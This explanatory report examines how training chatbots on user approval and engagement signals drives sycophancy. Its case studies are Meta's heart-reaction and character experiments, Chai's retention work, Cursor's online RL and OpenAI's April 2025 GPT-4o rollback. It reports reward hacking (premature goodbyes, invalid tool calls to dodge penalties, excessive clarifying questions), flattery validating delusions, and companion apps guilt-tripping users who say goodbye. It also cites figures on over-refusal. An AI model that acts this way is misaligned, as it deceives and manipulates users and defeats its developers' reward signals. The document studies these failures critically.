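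The same researchers tested what happens when truth and agreement conflict. They wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions and compared corrections with persuasive replies that endorsed the mistake. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so the test measured whether they could recognize a good argument more than whether they enjoyed being agreed with.

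Later work has separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. A chatbot should normally agree with a user who is right, and a preference for such replies is harmless. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply supported or challenged it. They applied this to conversations from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment that contained at least one claim.

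People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one in all three datasets, but in many pairs the two were equally agreeable. The table below, calculated from the published shares, leaves out such ties and shows how often people preferred a reply that differed from the other in the stated way. Wrong agreement means failing to challenge a claim that needed correction, and wrong pushback means strongly challenging a valid one.

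| Dataset | More agreeable reply wins | Reply with wrong agreement wins | Reply with wrong pushback wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 52% | 50% | 39% |

On average, then, replies that wrongly agree with users have a small advantage or none, but a small advantage can add up under repeated selection. Suppose 20 percent of a model's replies to mistaken users wrongly agree with them, and users choose between two replies as they did on Arena. Under the idealized filter described earlier, the share would rise to just under 22 percent after one round and pass 50 percent in the fourteenth round. Other training signals could easily cancel a pressure this weak.

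The averages also hide large differences between subjects. When Arena users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, they preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, the gap for such claims was slightly negative. The researchers suggest that the way people are asked affects the result, since Arena voters pick a personal favorite, while the Community Alignment study was designed to draw out people's values. The grading is also uncertain. The main grader matched the majority of human labelers on 92 percent of 299 test items, but when two other language models graded the same replies, agreement on which ones were inappropriate was only moderate. Still, users preferred agreeable replies overall in each dataset, whichever model did the grading.

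### Advice about personal conflicts

Experiments on interpersonal advice have also found a clear preference for sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one of these two approaches.

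Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and reported more trust in their source. They also rated themselves 13 percent more likely to return with similar questions. Yet the replies made them 25 to 62 percent more convinced that they were in the right, and 10 to 28 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

Each participant saw only one kind of reply, as a user does before pressing a thumbs-up button. Those who saw flattery could not compare it with criticism, which may partly explain why the preference is clearer than in datasets where raters choose between replies. The subject also matters, since much of the preference data concerns facts in which the rater has no personal stake.

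The experiments do not show how strongly users prefer flattery to a neutral or tactful reply. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people in their trials often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured whether participants intended to return, which is weaker evidence than retention itself.

Chatbots already endorse users often enough for selection to act on many such replies. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases.

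Many people say they dislike flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Users complained about replies that opened with praise for their question. Some tested the chatbot with deliberately bad business ideas or gave the same prompt to a rival model. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted affirmation and found it helpful. The researchers searched for words related to flattery to find the posts, so we can't tell from them how common these attitudes are.

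These complaints are compatible with the experiments. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest. Users may therefore mark down flattery they recognize while still rewarding flattery they mistake for a fair assessment.

### Sycophancy from other sources

User approval is only one possible cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training contributed. Some forms of sycophancy then increased during reinforcement learning.

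Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested two other causes. First, they trained a small Llama model on scores from a language model that judged replies by written criteria. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favor agreement. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show these values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained to show the opposite. With 20 randomly chosen values, training increased wrongful agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Replacing users with an automatic judge therefore doesn't by itself remove the pressure to agree.

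They also found that sycophancy can increase without any training. When they placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the user's message, wrong agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The profiles and messages were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to such information, not how often the problem occurs in real products.

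### What approval gets right

Users notice many real faults, and they complain far more often than they praise. The reward models that Peng and colleagues trained on WildChat did best at telling accurate replies from merely attractive ones. On a difficult test that pairs correct replies with wrong ones in a more attractive style, the larger model chose correctly 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for the best of eight conventional reward models. It also came first on a separate test of factual correctness. The researchers attribute this to users complaining when a long, polished answer turns out to be wrong. Results on other tests were mixed. On RewardBench, a widely used general test, the model scored 86.0 percent, while seven of the eight conventional models scored between 89 and 95.1 percent.

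Peng and colleagues also used their reward model to improve a chatbot. They had a Llama model write several replies to each of 20,000 prompts and trained it to prefer those that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6 percent, with gains in mathematics as well as writing. When the researchers compared datasets of equal size, the one with feedback from ten times as many users consistently produced the better reward model.

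Raw feedback is a less dependable training signal. Liu and colleagues used KTO to train two small models, Mistral and Vicuna, directly on replies that users had praised or complained about. With WildChat feedback, Mistral's score on a benchmark of difficult user requests rose from −19.0 to 11.7, while Vicuna's fell from 26.0 to 24.3. With LMSYS feedback, Vicuna's score fell more, to 21.3, and Mistral's barely changed. The logged replies came from older models, which limits what a newer model can learn by imitating them.

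Approval is also a useful check on chatbots that refuse or object too readily. On Arena, replies that wrongly challenged a valid claim lost about three out of four comparisons with replies that did not. In PRISM, a dataset in which people discussed contested subjects with chatbots, Movva and colleagues found that replies with substantive information about abortion had a win rate 11 points higher. Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic lowered the win rate by 14 points, and asserting a definitive opinion instead of staying neutral lowered it by 8. These users preferred chatbots that discussed the subject without taking sides.

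## What happened when companies optimized for reactions and retention?

Meta, Chai Research and Cursor have each used live users' behavior to help train a model or choose its replies, and have published some of the results. Meta used heart reactions on its general chatbot and a wider mix of signals on its AI characters. Chai Research used conversation length and retention on its companion app, where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models and tracks what programmers do with the code those models suggest.

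### Meta's experiment with hearts

Heart reactions are so rare on Meta AI that a random sample would give a reward model few examples of replies that received one. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of one million replies in which one in ten had a heart. When the reward model compared a reply that had a heart with one that didn't, it scored the reply with the heart higher about 85 percent of the time. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the researchers expected it to improve only the chatbot's tone or style.

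They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama chatbot. All three learned from a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on expert raters' choices. The heart reward was weighted 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Each reward had its own set of prompts, and the heart reward's came from real conversations. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely, while a KL penalty limited how far the model could drift.

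Meta then assigned users to the three versions at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
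| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent gain means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 to 18.7 percent. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent, but one enthusiastic user can send many prompts and put hearts on many of the replies.

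Helpfulness fell by about 4 percent with the lower heart weight and 16 percent with the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary, but the difference between two scores is more meaningful. The first and third versions differed by 0.25. By the Bradley–Terry formula, if two replies differ by that much, raters would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56 percent of the time.

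The most visible change was in tone. The heart-trained versions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies stayed about the same length. The test measured hearts, so it doesn't show whether the warmer tone also brought people back.

### Saying goodbye too often

The heart reward also led to reward hacking. Because people often use hearts to end a chat, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and reinforcement learning then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, whether or not the user was leaving. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times in a row, and the version with the highest heart weight said goodbye after each message.

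When the reward scores each reply separately, a model can easily learn to end conversations early because it isn't penalized for cutting them short. Both versions trained on heart reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Most of the extra hearts probably came from changes other than the extra goodbyes, such as the warmer tone. In a million messages, the version with weight 0.3 would use "bye" about 21,000 more times than the baseline. If those messages still received hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for about 21 of the 280 additional hearts.

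Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights for the heart reward and choosing a moderate one. Repetitive goodbyes appeared only at weight 0.3, although the word was already almost three times as common at 0.1. They also suggest counting the heart reward only when a reply has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye could then still score well when the user is leaving, but not in the middle of a conversation.

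### Refusals and role-play

Han and colleagues tried to reduce the reward model's bias against valid refusals by using a lightweight safety classifier to remove the training examples that caused it, but the bias hardly changed. They kept the adversarial examples instead of filtering heavily, and relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias.

Peng and colleagues had more success when they corrected 572 labels in WildChat, probably in part because they could look for users who had complained about a refusal. The heart data contain no complaints, so there was nothing similar to find and correct.

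The safety reward offset most of the heart reward's pressure toward unsafe responses. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point, and tripling the heart reward's weight did not raise them further. But all three versions had the safety reward, so the experiment does not show what the heart reward would have done without it.

Among the ten most common uses of the chatbot, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. These conversations already drew the most hearts, and they would probably make up an even larger share of the positive examples if Meta trained its next reward model on hearts given to the new chatbot.

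Han and colleagues sorted conversations by what the user had asked for, so the increase in role-play reflects chats in which users wanted role-play and liked the result more than before. It does not mean that the chatbot started playing characters unprompted. The goodbyes are better evidence of a change in default behavior, because the chatbot said them to people who had given no sign of leaving.

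### Engagement as the goal for Meta's AI characters

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company made engagement the explicit goal for these characters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024.

They compared versions in seven-day A/B tests, measuring engagement breadth (the average share of measurement periods in which a user engaged at all) and engagement depth (the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once). Seven of the eight versions improved both, raising breadth by up to 8.8 percent and depth by up to 19.4 percent. Some of the gains came from changes other than better replies. Letting users request pictures, for example, raised breadth by 1.7 percent in one test.

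Engineers could not train directly on a week of user behavior, because it yields no score for any single reply. Instead, trained raters ranked replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model based on these rankings provided the main training signal. The engineers also built smaller models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or thumb, or write feedback.

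The main failure came with version 12. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time on prompts from real users, a higher rate than for any successful version, but only 43.7 percent of the time on prompts from internal testing. When users tried version 12, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9 percent. Version 12 had learned to score well on one kind of conversation without becoming more engaging. One visible sign of this was its heavy use of emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning sign and aim for about 60 percent.

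They also concluded that the models of user signals were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward model favors long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common, so the reward model favors flattery and farewells.
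- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict reactions by recognizing the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply.
- Reward models rely too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the chat.

The second problem also produced the goodbyes on Meta AI. The third matters less when training compares replies to the same prompt, because those replies all start from the same kind of conversation. Training could still reward a reply that steers an ordinary chat toward the kind of conversation that usually gets good reactions.

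After these findings and the failure of version 12, Meta gave the user signals a smaller role. Models that predicted whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up helped rank candidate replies for fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning relied on the raters' preferences. The raters still judged how engaging a reply was, so the goal changed less than the source of the signal.

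The choice of prompts caused a separate problem. To find conversations where the model needed practice, engineers first selected those with low average reward scores. Longer conversations received systematically lower scores, so this method over-represented role-play and romantic prompts by a factor of four. Nie and colleagues switched to prompts on which the model's replies received widely varying scores. They also limited each character to 3 percent of the training conversations, regardless of popularity, and could match the mix of conversations to the original traffic. These are practical versions of the quotas that counteract a shift in prompts.

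During training, a chatbot can pick up a habit from earlier messages in a conversation even if the reward model cannot detect it. In one experiment, engineers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the chatbot's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages. Another possible cause is that the reward model gave higher scores to excited wording, which tends to come with emojis.

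Some behavior also improved during training for engagement. On real users' prompts, refusals of acceptable requests fell from over 20 percent to under 5 percent across the 15 versions. By version 8, violations of a character's instructions had fallen from 26.6 to 5.8 percent, partly because raters labeled and corrected them. But version 7, the last before launch, scored 50.5 percent on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68 percent for Meta's general Llama model of the same size.

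### Chai's early work on retention

Chai Research tried to increase retention several years earlier, with a much weaker model. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels and other literature. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and a reward model chose the one to send based on predicted user approval. This selection did not change the chatbot itself.

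The researchers compared three reward models with a system that had none. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new version, and the third whether both would happen. Each group of new users kept the same system for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies that users regenerated | Retention on day 30 |
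|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest improvement in retention. A reward model that predicted whether users would accept a reply had little effect on conversation length but raised retention about twice as much. The margins of error on the retention figures were about 4.5 percentage points, so a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. For Chai, reply acceptance was evidently a better predictor of whether users would return than conversation length was.

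Much of the benefit may have come from removing bad replies. When Chai asked users to rate messages from one to four stars, 84 percent received four. A reward model trained to avoid one-star replies lengthened conversations by 8.7 percent, and one trained to avoid one- and two-star replies lengthened them by 9.8 percent. One trained to seek four-star replies lengthened them by 1.2 percent, which was within the margin of error. The chatbot was a small model from 2023, so it probably produced many incoherent replies that the reward model could filter out. A current model would produce fewer, so the same filter might select more for charm or flattery.

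Chai also trained on replies that users had rewritten. The app lets people edit a bot's message to say what they wanted, which gives a more detailed signal than a rating. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) describes versions of a chatbot that was first trained on relatively safe literature and then on different sets of these edits. An automatic classifier scored the safety of 10,000 replies from each version. The retention figures compare each version with an earlier chatbot trained on unfiltered literature, which had a safety score of 50.5 percent.

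| Version | Safety score | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Safer literature, no user edits | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Only edits that passed a safety check | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| All user edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| All user edits, with unsafe replies blocked | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The chatbot trained on all the edits was less safe but kept more users than the one trained only on the safe edits. If the company had chosen between them by retention, it would have shipped the less safe one. But blocking unsafe replies raised retention again, so users probably did not return because of the unsafe content itself. The full set of edits was also larger and may have taught the chatbot more about what people wanted. Lu and colleagues give no margins of error. If theirs were similar to those of Irvine and colleagues, differences of seven percentage points between versions could be partly chance.

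### From thirty days to three hours

Measuring 30-day retention takes 30 days. In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, a January 2025 podcast interview, Chai's founder William Beauchamp called such tests far too slow. Chai instead shows users two replies from different models and asks which is better. About 5,000 replies are enough to rank a new model, which takes around three hours. The company tested at least 100 models a week this way, including models from outside developers, who could use the score to improve their next attempt.

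This greatly increases the amount of selection. Choosing the best of 100 models can apply up to 6.6 bits of selection in a week, while OpenAI's five major GPT-4o updates applied at most five bits in total. But Chai now selects the models users prefer in the moment and has to assume that those models also bring users back.

Beauchamp gave an example of how the faster measure can mislead. Chai's users find it funny when a bot swears, and he said he could make any model 20 percent funnier by training it to swear. He questioned whether this was a real or superficial improvement in quality. Chai has used a safety filter for such content, though he preferred to rely on more and better human feedback.

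Chai also continued to choose among several replies to each message, and by the time of the interview it was generating 16 at once. Beauchamp described predicting whether the user would respond as a simple starting point for a reward model. Another Chai paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), notes that retention may not match what a company really cares about, and measures engagement by the average time visiting users spend in the app. Given the 2023 results, this measure could favor long conversations over the replies most likely to bring people back. In *Applied Research*, on its website, Chai names engagement and monetization as measures that improve only when its AI does.

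### Replika and messages that delay a goodbye

Replika is another companion app with millions of users. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and co-authors studied how companion apps, including Replika and Chai, respond when a user says goodbye. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), many of the apps answered with emotionally manipulative messages. These messages led users to stay longer and write more, in some cases up to 14 times as much after their goodbye.

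These results show that such messages can keep people in a conversation, but not why the apps send them. A model could have learned them from engagement data, from fiction, or from instructions the company wrote for its characters. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare otherwise identical models trained with and without engagement signals. Similarly, complaints about unwanted sexual messages from a companion app can establish that the app sends them, but linking them to user votes would require evidence about how the company trained the model.

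A filter based on continued conversation would favor these messages, whatever their origin. Under the simplest version of Chai's labels, a reply counts as engaging if the user writes anything afterward, so a guilt-inducing goodbye that gets an answer would score higher than a friendly one after which the user leaves.

### Cursor's live training on programmers

Cursor has taken live training further than the chatbot companies in at least one respect, the speed of its updates. Its first system of this kind was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability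 p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if p is greater than 25 percent, so the model maximizes its reward by making a suggestion only when it is more than 25 percent likely to be useful. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on later suggestions. Cursor could release a new version and collect the data for the next training step within two hours.

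The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so for the same number of requests, programmers accepted almost as many suggestions as before, or slightly more. The acceptance rate rose almost entirely because the model showed fewer suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a coding model that reads files, edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), described a repeating cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version.

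In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in the code 2.3 percent more often, users sent 3.1 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent. The shorter delays might explain part of the drop in dissatisfied messages, since Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of delay shortened conversations on Chai by 3 percent.

The Cursor post describes two reward hacks. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. At first, Cursor threw away any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then started making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. Engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

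The second hack came from the reward for edits. Composer could be penalized for bad code but not for code it never wrote, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions were useful, and Cursor wanted Composer to ask when instructions were unclear. But the reward never discouraged Composer from asking more, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. Engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

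The simplified Tab reward has the same asymmetry, since showing no suggestion earns zero and showing a bad one earns a negative reward. This is useful for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, but a programmer who has asked Composer for a change loses time when it responds with an unnecessary question.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users will notice that their work is not getting done. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. In both of their examples, however, the reward left out something that mattered to users, and engineers had to find the omission.

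### Quick and slow signals

Training can encourage or discourage the same behavior depending on when a company measures approval. Users give hearts within moments, and optimizing for them made Meta AI say goodbye too often. A reward for continued conversation would discourage goodbyes and favor messages that keep the user from leaving. Similarly, thumbs-up data favored too few clarifying questions from Meta's characters, because users saved their approval for the final answer, while Cursor's reward for edits favored too many.

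Slow signals such as retention reflect more of the user's experience than immediate reactions do. A person who enjoyed a reply on Monday may discover by Friday that it was wrong, and not return. But retention is hard to tie to particular replies, and neither Chai nor Meta used it directly to reward them in these experiments. Both companies trained on faster signals instead, then used longer-term behavior to compare the resulting systems. In Chai's 2023 experiment, that comparison showed which of the faster signals worked best.

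Faster signals also allow more rounds of selection in a given time. The idealized filter needs 31 rounds to turn a 10 percent advantage in approval into a majority of replies. At one round every five hours, this would take less than a week. With a 30-day test between rounds, it would take over two and a half years. Real updates are smaller, but fast training still leaves less time to notice a harmful trend. It also lets companies correct mistakes sooner, if someone is measuring the right behavior.

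Waiting longer helps most when users can check the result in the meantime. Programmers can run their code, and edits that fail tend not to stay in the project. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to take on longer tasks, where feedback will be less frequent but clearer because users will judge a finished result. Companionship has no equivalent test, so a user who has become dependent on a companion app counts toward retention the same as one who finds it helpful.

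## What went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. The company published two explanations, and The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal later published accounts from employees, which suggest that GPT-4o had learned to please users well before April.

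### From release to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* reported that GPT-4o had become better at choosing when to save memories and at solving scientific and technical problems, and that subtle changes made its replies more proactive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the update had improved both intelligence and personality.

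Users complained right away. By the following Tuesday, Nolan (2025) was reporting complaints that the model's enthusiasm verged on sycophancy, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

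The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This reduced the problem quickly because it required no retraining. On Monday the company began to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

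### OpenAI's explanation

In a brief first post on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had tried to improve the model's default personality but had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

In its second, more technical post, on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, more recent training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

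An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while a new thumbs reward scores the flattering reply three points higher. The thumbs reward gets 20 percent of the total weight. Meanwhile another change, such as fresher training data, improves the flattering replies in other respects, so the primary reward now puts the candid reply only 0.7 points ahead. The candid reply's overall lead is then

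- 1 point with neither change
- 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points with the thumbs reward only
- 0.7 points with the other change only
- 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.04 points with both

With both changes, the flattering reply scores slightly higher, even though the primary reward has four times the weight of the thumbs reward. An engineer who tested each change separately, as OpenAI often does, would have found that the candid reply scored higher each time. OpenAI also evaluates the combined model, but in April it had no release test for sycophancy.

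OpenAI was cautious in its diagnosis, calling it an "early assessment". It wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not explain what the primary reward measured, and it published neither the weights nor any ablations. Without a comparison like Meta's test of different heart weights, outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed, or whether the update would have been sycophantic without it.

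In its posts, OpenAI described a new signal that did harm in combination with other changes. Other accounts are firmer about the cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says OpenAI gave more weight to user satisfaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That finding may reflect internal analysis that OpenAI did not publish.

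### Why the checks missed it

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred the replies from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

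Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track usage, and that this was controversial among colleagues used to judging a system by its research value. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company.

The A/B test was a second filter after training, but it was unlikely to catch the flattery because HH had already learned partly from what users liked. More participants would not have solved this problem. If flattery made none of the measures worse, a larger test would only have made the favorable result more precise.

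The offline evaluations also looked good, because none of them measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and its release process did not yet include its research on mirroring and emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

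Before each release, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talks to the model and judges how it feels to use. A member of the team told the newspaper that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

The accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some found the behavior slightly off and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told The New York Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be accurate if staff raised the issue in chat but did not record it as a formal test result. OpenAI released HH because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

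It is less clear why the A/B participants liked a model that drew so many complaints. People who post complaints are not a representative sample, so the average user may have liked HH throughout. Participants may also have seen only a few flattering replies, each pleasant on its own, while people who used the model all weekend noticed a pattern. Public mockery then showed others what to look for. That guidance could matter a great deal, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often describe a sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. OpenAI has not published the test data needed to choose between these explanations.

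### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. But OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so it made GG the default again.

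The date fits the GPT-4o update of 27 March in OpenAI's release notes. The company described the update as more intuitive, creative and collaborative, with slightly fewer emojis, and did not mention sycophancy.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead identifies the restored model as a version from November 2024. The newspaper's account is probably more reliable because it draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The confusion may have arisen because the March update, when released, did not yet have a dated version in the API, the service through which outside developers use OpenAI's models.

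Other signs of trouble appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the emails alerted the company to behavior it had not seen before.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. They describe people who returned to ChatGPT for hours each day through the spring and summer, long after OpenAI had withdrawn HH and restored the previous version. These cases therefore can't be attributed to the April update alone. They also don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because some of those affected might have become ill anyway.

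### Training on side-by-side choices

In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported a possible reason for the earlier sycophancy. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a training approach that OpenAI called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained a reward model on their choices. One person involved said engineers could put this reward model into their algorithm and "max out the score".

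Side-by-side choices give engineers far more information than rare reactions do. A choice between two evenly matched replies carries up to one bit, so a million choices carry up to a million bits. That is almost 90 times the most information that likes on a million replies could provide, if likes are as rare as hearts on Meta AI.

According to Schechner and colleagues, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI put an anonymous version on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), it did far better than expected. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and reached the top of LM Arena's rankings.

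OpenAI also tracked how much the model increased the number of daily users. One person who worked on it described the increase as a "wow" bump, much larger than a small but statistically significant one. Some colleagues had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

OpenAI's August 2024 update to GPT-4o is a small example of selecting a model by user preference without being able to fully explain what changed. The company said users tended to prefer the new version, based on experiments and feedback. It said it would have liked to explain exactly how the replies differed, but how to measure and describe such improvements was still a research problem.

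### How the accounts fit together

The accounts describe user approval at several points in GPT-4o's history.

| User signal | How OpenAI used it | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between two replies | Training GPT-4o before its release and in later updates | Schechner and colleagues |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Additional reward in the April 2025 update | OpenAI |
| Preferences and daily return in A/B tests | Choosing HH from several candidates | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |

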